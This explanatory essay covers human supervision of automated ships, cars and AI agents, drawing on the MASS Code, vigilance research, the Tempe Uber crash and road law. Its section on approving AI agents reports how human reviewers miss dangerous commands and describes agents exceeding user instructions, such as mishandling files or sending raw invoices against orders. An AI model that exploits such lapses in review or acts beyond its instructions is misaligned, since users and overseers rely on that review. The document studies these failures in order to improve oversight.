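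Only one location should have control at a time, and both the ship and the centre should clearly show which one has it. Otherwise, an officer on the bridge and an operator ashore might give orders that are each sensible but combine badly, such as one to turn and one to stop. Each might also assume that the other was in control.

An override from shore depends on the communications link. The Code calls for a link that keeps its full capacity after any single failure, with further backups as the risk assessment requires. When capacity falls, the system should send data in an order of priority set in advance. If steering commands rank ahead of video, which needs far more capacity, the operator could still order a turn but might no longer see what the ship was turning towards.

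If the link fails altogether, the ship should enter a fallback state when necessary, and its machinery should tolerate the loss. If intruders have compromised the centre, the ship should be able to disconnect from it. The ship then stays in a fallback state until it has a secure connection, or control passes to another location, which may be on board.

During such a failure the master cannot intervene but is still responsible, because the Code makes the master responsible "at all times". Suppose the link fails when the bulk carrier from the earlier crossing is four miles away and 14 minutes from a collision, and the link returns ten minutes later. The ships are then little more than a mile apart, and the operator has about four minutes to work out what has happened, choose a manoeuvre and wait for a heavy ship to respond.

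A remotely operated ship must therefore be able to avoid a collision without its operator, at least for as long as the link might be down. An owner who chose remote operation to avoid proving that software can keep a look-out must still prove it, though for shorter periods and perhaps with the ship moving slowly. The alternative is to restrict the ship to waters where the link is very reliable and another vessel can reach it quickly, which is more practical on a short coastal route than in mid-ocean.

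### Autonomy with a human in charge

Friedman (2026), in *A new International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships*, argues that the Code seems to contradict itself because it defines autonomy by the absence of human intervention but requires human oversight and control. Friedman worked from an advanced draft of the Code. She thinks the drafters acknowledged the problem without resolving it, and she doubts that a function could be completely autonomous in practice. She also finds it unclear whether a remote operations centre could run without people, with the systems ashore and on board communicating with each other.

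The adopted text answers part of this. It defines a remote operator as a qualified person, so a server could not be one. It also lets remote operators fill posts in a ship's minimum manning. The manning rules, which Friedman cites as further evidence of the contradiction, therefore do not always require people on board.

The best reply to the main objection is that the two provisions cover different things. In the adopted text, "autonomous" describes a process or piece of equipment that can determine control actions without human intervention "under specified conditions". The requirement for human control applies to the operation of the ship as a whole. Software can therefore steer a ship for a week without human intervention while a master retains the power to intervene, just as a lift with an emergency stop is still automatic.

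This removes the logical contradiction but leaves a practical difficulty. Someone in the building can press a lift's emergency stop without knowing anything about lifts, but a person who takes over a ship has to know where it is, what is around it and what the software was about to do. If operators must always be ready to take over, they have to keep working even while the function runs without their intervention. Under the Code, then, a ship can steer autonomously and still need human supervision.

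Friedman suggests that keeping a human in charge might also help with pollution law. UNCLOS defines marine pollution as something people cause, so she asks whether a spill caused directly by an autonomous system would count. It almost certainly would, because the definition covers what people introduce into the sea "directly or indirectly", and people load the fuel and send the ship out.

### Crews and shore staff in 2026

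The *Yara Birkeland*, a small electric container ship in Norway, is the best-known attempt to move a crew ashore. Under the original timetable, given in Baughen's *Who is the master now?*, a captain and a small crew would test the ship from late 2018, and fully autonomous operation would start in 2020. The ship entered commercial service in April 2022, and the shipping association BIMCO (2022) reported that the crew would move to a control centre ashore in 2023.

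The ship made its first fully autonomous voyage in March 2023, under human supervision, but kept a crew of three because of "regulatory issues", according to Yara, the fertiliser company whose cargo it carries. In 2024 Kongsberg, which supplies the technology, reported that people were still on the bridge at all times to comply with the law. The crew had fallen from five to three, and was due to fall to two when the technician moved ashore.

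The project moved the engineering work ashore first. Kongsberg explained that a chief engineer already spends much of the time monitoring automated systems. It planned for one person ashore to manage a range of systems on the *Yara Birkeland* and on *Marit* and *Therese*, two electric barges that the grocery company ASKO operates. This is consistent with STCW, which is stricter about presence on the bridge than in the engine room.

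According to Workboat365's *Massterly Reaches Three-Vessel Remote Supervision Milestone*, the operating company, Massterly, received approval in July 2025 to operate one ship from shore, and in October to operate two ships per operator. It began a trial with three in February 2026. On the first shift, one technician ashore supervised all three ships and coordinated with the bridge teams on board. The two people on the bridge of *Therese* hoped to join their colleague on land eventually. The technician said that talking to the crews made the work possible, and that "otherwise it would be quite lonely here".

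In early 2026, after nearly four years of commercial service, the *Yara Birkeland* still had people on its bridge, despite an unusually easy route. The voyage is 11 nautical miles long, takes about an hour, and stays within Norway, so one government's rules decide most questions. If a crew is still necessary there, a ship that calls at ports in ten countries is unlikely to sail without one soon. The trial is good evidence that an engineer's monitoring can move ashore, but it provides little evidence about the master or navigating officer, since neither role had moved.

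Japan's MEGURI 2040 project is trying to prepare the technology, rules and operations for commercial use. IMO's report describes the project's second-stage trials, with four ships and two remote operations centres. That is two ships per centre, though a centre may have several operators on duty.

### One operator and several ships

Moving one operator ashore for each ship reduces the need for living quarters on board and may make the job more attractive, but it doesn't save labour. The Norwegian trial saves labour because one technician serves three ships. Krogness, in *Autonomous Technology Makes it Possible to be a Mariner*, describes a more ambitious arrangement, in which one onshore bridge crew can monitor several uncrewed vessels at once, and the vessels navigate themselves and notify navigators ashore when they need support.

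How many ships an operator can handle depends on how often two of them need help together. Suppose each of *n* ships needs attention a fraction *p* of the time, independently of the others. The probability that two or more need it at the same moment is

$$P = 1 - (1-p)^n - np(1-p)^{n-1}$$

The subtracted terms are the probability that no ship needs attention and the probability that exactly one does. If each ship needs attention 5% of the time (an invented figure), the results are:

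| Ships | Two or more need attention | Time per day | Chance that another ship also needs attention when a given ship does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.7% | 10 minutes | 10% |
| 6 | 3.3% | 47 minutes | 23% |
| 10 | 8.6% | 2 hours 4 minutes | 37% |
| 20 | 26.4% | 6 hours 20 minutes | 62% |

The 3.3% figure for six ships is low partly because it is an average over the whole day, including the hours when no ship needs anything. The last column is more relevant to a ship in difficulty: nearly a quarter of the time, at least one of the other five also needs the operator. With 20 ships, the total demand equals the operator's entire time. The operator would then fall further and further behind, because idle hours cannot be saved for when several ships call at once. The table also assumes that each need ends on schedule. If a ship has to wait for help, its problem lasts longer and overlaps with more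 of the others.

How much a delay matters depends on the task. A question about engine temperature can wait ten minutes, but a crossing ship four miles away may need attention sooner. A safety case for one operator and six ships should therefore compare how long each kind of problem can wait with how long the operator is likely to be busy.

The Code sets no maximum number of ships for an operator or a master. It calls for a separate manning document for each ship and an overall plan that each flag State concerned must approve. If a second ship is added to a centre approved for one, the assumptions behind the approval may need to be reviewed. But the requirement that operators always be able and prepared to take over is hard to reconcile with sharing one operator among several ships. An operator guiding one ship past a ferry is not prepared to take over another. On a strict reading, one operator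 can be responsible for several ships only if a colleague is free to step in.

Ships wait much less often when the operators in a centre share them all than when each operator has a fixed group. If two operators have ten ships each, at least one ship is waiting 16.5% of the time, because one operator may have two calls while the other has none. If they share all 20, a ship waits only when three or more need attention, which happens 7.5% of the time. Under the Code, workstations should be able to pass a ship's alerts to one another, which allows for this sharing. However, each operator must then be familiar with 20 ships instead of ten, and under the Code anyone who takes over a watch should know the ship fully.

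The weakest assumption is that the ships need attention independently of one another. Fog may cover a whole strait, a satellite failure may affect every ship that uses the satellite, and ships with the same software may have trouble with the same situation. Suppose six ships each still need attention 5% of the time, but for 1% of the time a common cause makes all of them need it at once. The share of time in which two or more need attention hardly changes, at 3.2%. But all six now need it at once for about 88 hours a year, compared with about half a second a year if their needs were independent. An owner who plans staffing from average workload would miss this almost completely. Extra operators on call would help with fog, which forecasters can often predict, but not with a sudden satellite failure, when operators could not reach the ships at all.

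The Code allows only one master per ship at a time, but it doesn't prevent one person from being master of six ships. In an emergency, dedicated operators "including the master" should be able to take control of the affected ship until the emergency is over. The master of the other five ships is then fully occupied elsewhere. Another master could take over, but would first need time to learn what those ships are doing. The IMO committee decided in May 2026 that the Code did not yet need separate provisions on delegating a master's tasks. A flag State that approves such an arrangement should at least require a second master on duty who already knows the ships.

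## How well people watch over automated systems

Under the MASS Code, operators ashore should always be able and prepared to take over. This assumes that people can watch a system that rarely needs them and still notice when it does. The psychologist Norman Mackworth was the first to test that assumption systematically, after the Royal Air Force asked for help with a wartime problem. Radar observers on long flights over the Bay of Biscay were well trained and had every reason to try hard, but according to *Workload Transition*, as the watch went on they missed more and more of the blips that indicated German U-boats.

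In 1948 Mackworth published results from a laboratory version of the task, the Clock Test. For two hours, participants watched a pointer move around a blank dial, one small step a second. They had to respond whenever it made a double step, which happened 12 times every half-hour. They missed about 16% of the double steps in the first half-hour, about 26% in the second, and slightly more after that. Shorter sessions, breaks and feedback improved their performance, and amphetamines improved it for a while.

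### Why watchers miss things

Psychologists call the decline that Mackworth measured the vigilance decrement. It doesn't depend on automation, so both a traditional look-out scanning an empty horizon with binoculars and an operator ashore are subject to it.

Over-reliance on automation is a different problem, because it can affect even a rested operator at the start of a shift. An operator who relies too much on software checks it less often, or accepts its answer despite evidence that it is wrong. Reliable software makes this more likely. Suppose a ship's software misjudges one encounter in 10,000, and an operator sees 20 encounters a shift (both figures are invented). On average, the operator will work 500 shifts, or about two years, before seeing a mistake, and until then every check will seem unnecessary. Checking less is a fairly reasonable response, so it is hard to train people out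 of it.

An operator can also lose situational awareness, which Mica Endsley defined in 1995 as perceiving what is around, understanding it and predicting what it will do next. An officer who has steered through traffic for an hour has built up this awareness by making decisions, but an operator who suddenly takes over the same ship has to start from nothing. That operator may be awake, distrust the software and answer the alarm within a second, and still not know which of six vessels on the screen matters. Porathe, in *Alarm and hand-over concepts for human remote operators of autonomous ships*, also warns that operators who seldom need to intervene may gradually lose their skills and "ship sense".

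Rest helps against the vigilance decrement, but it does little about trust justified by two years of experience. An operator who is rested and sceptical may still not know where the ferry is.

### Taking over at short notice

Veitch, Alsos and colleagues (2024), in *Human factor influences on supervisory control of remotely operated and autonomous vessels*, put 32 people, some navigators and some gamers, in charge of simulated ships. The participants monitored one or three vessels for 5 or 30 minutes, then had 20 or 60 seconds to intervene. Some had decision-support software. Each participant faced one event that the system detected before handing over control and one that they had to detect themselves.

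Participants did worse when they supervised three vessels, when they had less time, and when they had no decision support. Navigators and gamers performed similarly. Longer monitoring affected boredom but had only minor effects on performance, which is mildly encouraging for human watchkeeping. However, Mackworth's participants also did best in their first 30 minutes, and a shift in a remote operations centre lasts much longer. The three-vessel result is bad news for owners who hope to save labour by giving each operator several ships.

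Ships' masters already take over at short notice when a junior officer calls them to the bridge. Wróbel, Formela and colleagues surveyed 47 masters about such calls for *Time Budget for Merchant Ship Control Takeover* (September 2025). On average, the masters said they needed 2.9 minutes to reach the bridge and understand the situation in an emergency, and 6.1 minutes in routine circumstances. Some said they needed up to ten minutes in an emergency. The masters gave these times from memory, and an operator already at a console doesn't have to get to the bridge. But in the earlier crossing with the bulk carrier, an operator whose link came back after ten minutes had only about four minutes left. If that operator took as long as the average master in an emergency, about one minute would remain to choose a manoeuvre and wait for a heavy ship to respond.

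The survey also gives a reason to keep a person on the bridge. In their most stressful calls, 27 of 37 masters found the officer's handover effective, but only 18 found the bridge alarms effective. An officer can mention that a fishing boat has been behaving oddly, while an operator who takes over from software has only what the system displays.

Experiments with drivers usually give them seconds to take over from the car. In *Highly automated driving*, a 2025 simulator experiment, participants could read a text while the car drove itself, and had eight seconds to regain control after an alert. In *The arousal paradox in critical task performance in automated driving*, also from 2025, the seat reclined so that participants could sleep. When they needed to take over, the system raised the backrest, and they had 30 seconds before the car came to a standstill.

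Drivers can resume control well before they steer steadily, so whether such periods are long enough depends on which of these counts as taking over. Eriksson and Stanton found in 2017 that 26 drivers in a simulator took between about two and 26 seconds to resume control when nothing was urgent. In an experiment that Merat and colleagues published in 2014, drivers needed 35 to 40 seconds to steer steadily again.

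### Approving what AI agents do

People who review an AI agent's actions can often take as long as they like, but they may have to review hundreds of actions a day. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, can ask for permission before it runs a command. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of these requests. Most of the commands are probably safe, so the high approval rate doesn't prove that users are careless. But users reject 39% of the agent's proposed plans, which suggests that they read plans but approve commands without reading them. A quarter of interactive sessions start with the permission checks switched off.

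Anthropic also tested reviewers directly, using 1,053 paid testers recruited through a research vendor. Partway through each session, it replaced one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers blocked it. The rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests, a much steeper decline than Mackworth found. Anthropic's automated classifier blocked 89.0% of the same commands. The testers caught only six that the classifier missed, so using both would have raised the total to 89.6%.

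Anthropic was about to make this classifier the default, so it had an interest in the result. The testers also worked in a test environment, where they had nothing of their own to lose. But even if real users caught four times as many dangerous commands as the testers did, they would still miss nearly half.

In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), software practitioners described clicking through familiar prompts and sometimes skipping review under time pressure, so repeated approval may reflect habit or fatigue rather than growing trust. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports of agents mishandling files and finds that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases, users had approved actions automatically, and in 31, the approval request showed the command but not its effect on the files.

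People also struggle to keep reviewing finished work as its volume grows. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a software company whose chief technology officer had set a goal of doubling output with AI. It examined 196,212 pull requests (proposed code changes) from January 2024 to April 2026. Pull requests rose to 3.1 times their early-2025 level, but the number of reviewers rose to only 1.5 times, so each reviewer's load roughly doubled. The share of changes reviewed by any person fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written comment from a human reviewer fell from about 39% to 21%. Over the same period, the share reviewed by automated tools rose from about 19% to 84%.

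The share of changes that developers later reversed did not rise, which is evidence against a sudden drop in quality, though this measure excludes defects that take years to matter. It may also be a sign that approvals without comment never caught much. People approved about half of all changes this way both before and after AI arrived.

Reading more carefully does not always help either. Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026), in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, ran three studies of 12 people each. In the first, participants used a web-browsing agent, and one task was to work out how much a family would save by buying annual aquarium passes. Ten of 12 attempts ended with a wrong answer, even though participants could see the agent's steps. The researchers then designed a display that set out the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. People found errors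 faster with it, but they were not meaningfully more accurate, and when they missed an error they were more confident that the agent was right. Participants often said they had accepted a wrong answer because the agent's process looked reasonable.

### Where human review does better

The most favourable result for human review comes from a study of people who don't work in software. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, asked 113 of them to supervise an assistant through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. Participants who decided on each action individually blocked 59.6% of the excessive actions and allowed 94% of the actions the task required.

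Another group set rules in advance and blocked about 20 percentage points less. They could choose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each kind of action, and they chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules. As a result, most decisions came back to them during the day, when they approved two-thirds of the excessive actions they saw.

Participants who approved each action did more than four times as well as Anthropic's testers. The tasks differed in many ways, but the participants probably did better partly because they had only 18 requests to consider, all in plain language and about familiar things such as money and private messages. They were also selective about what they approved. Of the 34 people in this group, 30 let the assistant make an unrequested call to the airport, but only 12 let it read private messages.

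Better information also seems to help. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, studied a kind of harm that no single request reveals. For example, a user tells an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. The agent copies the raw invoices into a file and later asks to send that file to the auditor. The recipient is approved and the file name looks ordinary, so the request seems harmless to anyone who doesn't know what the file contains. Eighty volunteers, 20 for each kind of display, made 960 decisions about safe and unsafe requests:

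| What the reviewer saw | Unsafe requests approved | Safe requests approved |
|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% |
| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% |
| The details, the user's instructions and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% |
| The same facts, with the combined effect spelled out | 24.2% | 85.8% |

The difference between the last two rows could be due to chance, but the overall trend is clear. Even with the best display and no other tasks, reviewers in the study approved nearly a quarter of the unsafe requests.

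### The death of Elaine Herzberg

On the evening of 18 March 2018, Elaine Herzberg, aged 49, was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, away from any crosswalk. A Volvo that Uber had fitted with experimental self-driving software hit and killed her. Rafaela Vasquez, whom Uber employed to supervise the software, was in the driver's seat. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed the last seconds in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019):

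| Seconds before impact | What happened |
|---|---|
| 5.6 | The system detected Herzberg and classified her as a vehicle |
| 5.6 to 1.2 | It changed her classification several times and never predicted her path |
| 1.2 | It recognised that a collision was imminent, but held back from braking |
| About 1 | Vasquez looked up at the road |
| 0.2 | The system began to slow the car and sounded an alert |
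| 0.02 | Vasquez began to steer left |
| 0 | The car hit Herzberg at 39 mph |

The system never classified Herzberg as a pedestrian. Its design did not allow for people crossing outside a crosswalk, Fortune (2019) reported from the investigation. Smart Cities Dive, a trade news site, explains that the software could not predict where she was going because its label for her kept changing. Uber had also designed the system not to brake hard if braking could no longer prevent the crash, and relied on the operator to step in.

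Vasquez had been looking down towards the bottom of the centre console, where, according to the NTSB, she had put her phone at the start of the trip. (Her lawyers later said that she had been reading work messages on another device.) The car had been driving itself for about 19 minutes and was on its second loop of a set test route. The investigators concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. A rough calculation supports them. A car travelling at speed *v*, whose driver takes *t* seconds to react and then brakes at a rate *a*, stops in a distance of

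$$d = vt + \frac{v^2}{2a}$$

At 45 mph (20.1 metres per second), the car needed about 59 metres to stop, assuming a reaction time of 1.5 seconds and hard braking at 7 m/s². It covered that distance in 2.9 seconds, so an operator who noticed Herzberg three seconds before impact could have stopped in time. The alert came 0.2 seconds before impact, too late for anyone to do anything useful.

The NTSB gave Vasquez's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause, but much of its criticism was of Uber. The company had not properly assessed the risks of its software's limitations. It had switched off Volvo's collision warning and automatic braking without fully replacing them, and had cut the number of operators in each car from two to one. The investigators described Vasquez's long distraction as a typical effect of automation complacency, their term for over-reliance, and found that Uber had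 not adequately recognised this risk or effectively supervised its operators. They traced these failures to an inadequate safety culture. They also listed Arizona's weak oversight of testing and Herzberg's crossing of the road, possibly under the influence of drugs, as contributing factors. According to Fortune, Uber later told the investigators that its revised software would have begun braking more than four seconds before the impact.

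In 2019 prosecutors decided they had no basis for charging Uber with a crime. A grand jury indicted Vasquez for negligent homicide in 2020. Vasquez, the only person convicted, pleaded guilty in July 2023 to the lesser offence of endangerment and received three years of supervised probation.

### Elish's moral crumple zone

Madeleine Clare Elish, an anthropologist, described this pattern two years before the crash. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a collision to protect the people inside. Elish argues that in a highly automated system, the nearest human can become a "moral crumple zone", taking the blame for a failure they had little control over and so protecting the reputation of the technology and its makers. One of her examples is Air France flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009. Ice blocked the airspeed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and the pilots, who had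 little experience of flying by hand at that altitude, stalled the aircraft. Commentary afterwards focused more on the pilots' mistakes than on the automation, which had left them out of practice and then disconnected suddenly.

Tempe fits this argument only partly. Vasquez could have stopped the car, and picking up a phone is a choice, unlike the vigilance decrement. If the law excused every inattentive watcher, some would try less hard. But the RAF's observers were highly motivated and still missed U-boats, so the threat of punishment can't remove the problem. Elish's argument is more convincing when applied to Uber's decision to make Vasquez's attention the last safeguard. The company put one person in a car that usually drove itself, removed the backup systems, and relied on her to see what the software could not identify. It was predictable that some operator in that job would have a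 lapse of attention.

The master of an autonomous ship could be in a similar position, since the MASS Code makes the master responsible even while the link to the ship is down.

### Ways to make the job easier

Better alerts might help people watch more effectively. *Do Not Adjust Your Set!* tested a display for remote operators of automated vehicles that showed a visual alert ten seconds after a vehicle stopped. The alert reduced unnecessary interventions, which matters because an operator busy with a vehicle that doesn't need help may miss one that does. But an alert can report only what the system detects. *Foundation models on the bridge* (2025) proposes that when a ship's software recognises that something is wrong but needs a person's judgement, the ship should carry out one cautious manoeuvre while it waits, which the operator can override immediately. This could give the operator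 some of the three minutes that masters say they need. Such a manoeuvre would not have helped Herzberg unless the software had treated its changing labels as a sign of trouble.

Designers can also give the watcher something to do. In *Enhancing Pilot-Autopilot Collaboration in Cruising Operations Through Task Allocation*, 24 cadet pilots flew an Airbus A320 simulator at three levels of automation. Brain recordings indicated that the pilots were more aware when they controlled the thrust themselves than when the flight was fully automated. This greater alertness doesn't prove that they would have noticed a problem sooner, and giving pilots the task means giving up some automation that works.

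Another option is to plant false problems. Airports add images of fake weapons to X-ray scans of luggage, which gives screeners something to find and shows how many they miss. A remote operations centre could do the same with simulated vessels, as long as the operator could never mistake one for a real ship while steering. Anthropic's planted command was a test of this kind, and a firm that ran one every week would at least know whether its reviewers were reading.

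Limits on workload have the longest record of success, since Mackworth's participants already did better with breaks and shorter sessions. People overseeing AI agents may need a limit on the number of decisions as well as on hours, because the testers were catching only about one dangerous command in 20 after 50 requests. Such limits are expensive, since the company that He and colleagues studied would have needed about twice as many reviewers to keep each one's load at its old level.

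Reviewing an agent's work only at chosen points takes less human attention than reviewing every step. Suppose an agent takes 30 steps to finish a task and has a 2% chance of making a mistake at each. The chance of at least one mistake is 1 − 0.98³⁰, or about 45%. If a person checks only at the end, an early mistake can spoil all the later work that depends on it. A check after every ten steps limits the damage to ten steps and requires three decisions instead of 30. Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2025), in *When Should Users Check?*, developed a model that chooses such points to minimise the expected time, and tested it with 48 people. Tasks took 13.54% less time than with a single check at the end, and 81% of participants preferred the intermediate checks. A model designed to prevent harm rather than save time might choose different points, such as just before the agent does something it can't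 undo.

Choosing which actions a person must approve by type alone can miss mistakes. In the auditor example, the last step looked routine and the mistake came earlier, so reviewers also need to see what an action will complete. With that information, a brokerage could ask a person to approve a few large or irreversible orders a day and leave the rest to software. Decisions on a ship in traffic are harder to divide this way. The owner can schedule human approval of the voyage plan, but can't predict when the software will mistake a boat hauling nets for an ordinary vessel.

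## How road and aviation law replaced the driver and the pilot's eyes

If people are poor at watching automated systems, lawmakers can make the job easier or change who has to do it. Shipping law has so far kept the wording of its treaties and added a code to supplement them. Road law has changed the duty itself, and in aviation, engineers have begun to turn the pilot's duty to "see" into numerical standards that equipment can meet.

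### A driver "deemed" to be present

Article 8 of the *Convention on Road Traffic* requires a driver to be present and to be physically and mentally fit to drive. Every driver must also "at all times be able to control his vehicle", and the same sentence covers people guiding animals.

Governments disagreed about whether this requirement ruled out self-driving cars. In *New Technologies and Old Treaties*, Smith describes three positions. The strictest counts only a human who can steer, brake and accelerate as a driver. A looser one also accepts a human who sets the destination or can order the car to stop. The third is that the requirement does not apply to automated driving, because the drafters never considered it.

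Amending the 1968 Convention on Road Traffic would have settled whether it allowed automated driving, but it would have created a problem for the 47 states that, in 2020, also belonged to the 1949 Convention on Road Traffic. The 1949 treaty contains almost the same requirement, and no amendment to it has ever been accepted by the necessary two-thirds of its parties. If the states in both treaties amended the 1968 text on the ground that it prohibited automated driving, they would imply that the 1949 text still did.

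Their solution was article 34 bis, in force since 14 July 2022. Under it, the requirement to have a driver is "deemed to be satisfied" while a vehicle uses an automated driving system that complies with technical regulations and with national law on how such vehicles operate. Governments can read the article either as lifting a ban on these vehicles or as confirming that the old rule already allowed them. Smith calls this ambiguity deliberate and thinks it let governments move on from whether automated vehicles are legal to what would make them reasonably safe.

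The amendment defines an automated driving system as hardware and software that exercise "dynamic control" of a vehicle on a sustained basis. In the consolidated text on Overheid.nl (2022), the Dutch government's legal database, dynamic control includes monitoring the road, responding to events in traffic and planning manoeuvres. The system performs these tasks, but article 34 bis does not make it, or anyone else, the driver. The Convention also requires drivers to take extra care around children, elderly people and disabled people, and national law must determine who owes that duty when nobody is driving.

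The article has effect only in the country whose rules the system meets. According to the explanatory memorandum in UNECE's *Revised Amendment proposal to the 1968 Convention on Road Traffic* (2020), no country has to accept automated vehicles merely because another allows them. This limit works on roads, where a car can change mode or stop at a border. It would work less well for the cargo ship with the empty bridge, which meets ships registered in many countries on the high seas, where no government's territorial rules apply.

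### A computer as the "driver" in 2016

The United States, which belongs only to the 1949 Convention, had already tried interpreting its existing rules. In November 2015 Google asked the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal vehicle safety regulator, how its standards applied to a car without a steering wheel or pedals. The regulations defined a driver as the occupant who sits "immediately behind the steering control system", and nobody in Google's car could fit that description.

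NHTSA (2016) replied that it would treat the self-driving system as the driver. It reasoned that if no occupant could drive the car, the driver was "whatever (as opposed to whoever) is doing the driving". This functional reading, from the authority that enforces the rule, is similar to the one some lawyers propose for "sight and hearing" in the collision regulations.

NHTSA's interpretation settled less than Google wanted, because some standards refer to the driver's body. The brake standard requires a foot control, and another requires a headlamp switch that the driver can work by moving a "hand or foot". Software has no hands or feet, and NHTSA held that an interpretation cannot override plain language. It was more flexible about a rule requiring someone to depress the brake before the car can leave "park", since that wording does not require a foot, but it wanted to know how the software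 would apply the brake.

Software could meet the wording of other standards, but NHTSA had no way to check that it did. For example, mirrors must give the driver a certain view of the road behind. NHTSA accepted that the view could go to the software, but it had no test for whether software learned as much from sensors as a person does from mirrors. The test for the rear-view image depended on the position of the driver's eyes, and Google's software driver had no eyes. Because American manufacturers certify their own vehicles and NHTSA enforces the standards by testing them, it would not accept compliance that it could not test.

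Under the letter, NHTSA could write new standards, or Google could apply for an exemption by showing that its design provided equivalent safety. Anthony Foxx, then transportation secretary, called the interpretation significant but added that manufacturers still had to prove that their vehicles met the standards, according to Insurance Journal's *U.S. Safety Rules Key to Driverless Car Future* (2016). The letter covered only how manufacturers build cars, not who must obey a speed limit or who is liable for a crash. A court that accepted a camera as "sight" at sea would similarly still need a test of the camera's performance and somebody to hold responsible.

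### Britain's definition of driving without a watcher

The UK Parliament's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* (2024) deals with many of the questions that article 34 bis leaves to national law, though most of it is not yet in force. The government may authorise a vehicle that passes a self-driving test by being able to travel autonomously, safely and legally in stated places and conditions. A vehicle travels autonomously only if equipment controls it and no individual is monitoring it or its surroundings "with a view to immediate intervention in the driving". A car that needs someone to watch the road therefore fails the test. Under the MASS Code, by contrast, software may steer a ship, but people are expected to be able and prepared to take over.

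To travel legally, a self-driving vehicle must have an acceptably low risk of committing a traffic infraction. It commits one if it does something that would be an offence or incur a penalty charge had a person been in control. In applying this test, the authorities must assume that nothing can be proved about the imaginary person's state of mind. Running a red light counts, because a prosecutor does not need to prove what the driver was thinking. The test lets the authorities apply traffic law to software without deciding whether software can be careless or intend anything.

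### The careful and competent driver

The Act requires the government to publish safety principles that aim to make automated vehicles at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers", and to make British roads safer than they would be without automated vehicles. The UK government's *Automated vehicles* (2026), a consultation on the draft principles, proposes that matching the safety of those drivers should be the minimum.

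A careful and competent driver is safer than the average driver, because the average includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at a phone. To use invented figures, suppose these impaired or distracted drivers cover 5% of all miles and crash ten times as often as careful ones. If careful drivers have one crash per million miles, the average is 0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × 10 = 1.45 crashes per million miles, so the careful driver's rate is about 31% below the average. A car only 10% safer than average would not meet the standard of a careful and competent driver.

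Some people who responded to the government's earlier call for evidence wanted a higher standard than careful and competent driving, since a computer does not get tired and can have better sensors. Companies replied that nobody had defined or measured such a standard. The government agreed with the companies, and also wanted to match a new UN regulation on automated driving systems. The companies are right that a standard needs a definition, but the one they prefer has the same weakness, because the call for evidence produced no clear definition of careful and competent driving.

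The draft therefore describes behaviour. Its ten principles include:

- obeying traffic law and the Highway Code
- predicting, detecting and responding to hazards
- driving predictably
- interacting safely with vulnerable road users and the emergency services
- operating only within the limits of the vehicle's design

The Dutch vehicle authority, RDW, is considering a more concrete benchmark for lane-keeping systems, namely a driver good enough to enter the training programme for driving examiners.

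The government rejected a numerical target, such as a set percentage fewer collisions than human drivers, because early fleets will be too small to produce statistically significant results. A ship's clean record is weak evidence for the same reason. Testing behaviour has the advantage that an examiner can do it before anyone gets hurt. But behaving like a careful driver does not guarantee that a vehicle is as safe as one, although the consultation assumes it does. A car could signal, brake and give way perfectly for weeks and still have a rare fault like that of the Uber car in Tempe, which failed to recognise a woman pushing a bicycle.

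The consultation cites research by Waymo, a US driverless taxi operator, that found 85% fewer crashes causing serious injury over 56.7 million miles. If that figure held in Britain, such cars would easily beat the careful driver in the example above. But the research is Waymo's own and covers only one company. London Assembly Transport Committee's *Who's driving the future of autonomous transport in London?* (2026) reports that San Francisco's former transport director doubted operators' safety claims, and the committee was not convinced that American results would apply in London.

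### The person in the seat

Some vehicles will drive themselves for only part of a journey. The Act uses the term "user-in-charge" for someone who sits in position to control such a vehicle while its self-driving feature is engaged. This person is immune from prosecution for the way the vehicle drives. If the car runs a red light while the user-in-charge is reading a newspaper, the user-in-charge has committed no offence.

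In other respects the user-in-charge is still legally the driver. The immunity does not cover a driver's condition or qualifications, so being drunk or unlicensed remains an offence. It also does not cover unpaid tolls, leaving the car where it is illegally parked, or deliberately tampering with the car so that it drives itself where it is not authorised to.

The main duty of attention left is to respond to a transition demand, the car's request that the person take control within a set period. The government must impose requirements to ensure, as far as reasonably practicable, that:

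- anyone who may legally be a user-in-charge can perceive the demand, including people with disabilities
- the period is long enough to prepare for and take control
- the car drives safely and legally in the meantime
- the car gives a second alert when the period ends
- the car deals safely with a person who has not responded

An occupant who sleeps through the demand loses the immunity when the period for responding ends, and could be prosecuted if the car then breaks the law. But the immunity continues if the offence happens because the car failed to deal safely with an unresponsive person, as it should have done. The law thus provides for missed demands by making the car's design the last safeguard.

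The Act does not set the length of the period. In the experiment by Merat and colleagues, drivers needed 35 to 40 seconds to steer steadily again, and a car at 70 mph covers 1.1 to 1.3 kilometres in that time. A period based on how quickly people grab the wheel would be much too short.

The Act also protects people who take over just before a crash. If something the vehicle did while driving itself leads to an offence after the handover, the person is guilty only if their own driving then fell below the standard of a careful and competent driver in the circumstances. This directly remedies part of what Elish called the moral crumple zone, although the accused must prove that they were the user-in-charge at the relevant time.

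### Companies in the driver's place

Every authorised vehicle must have an "authorised self-driving entity", which is generally responsible for ensuring that the vehicle continues to pass the self-driving test. The entity must be of good repute and financial standing, and capable of doing the job. If the vehicle commits an infraction, the government can suspend its authorisation or order the entity to prevent similar infractions, compensate people affected or pay a penalty.

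Journeys with no user-in-charge also need a licensed operator responsible for detecting and responding to problems on the way, such as a breakdown or a passenger falling ill. The UK Parliament also made it an offence to use a vehicle with neither a person able to control it nor a licensed operator overseeing it. The maximum sentence is life imprisonment if the vehicle kills someone.

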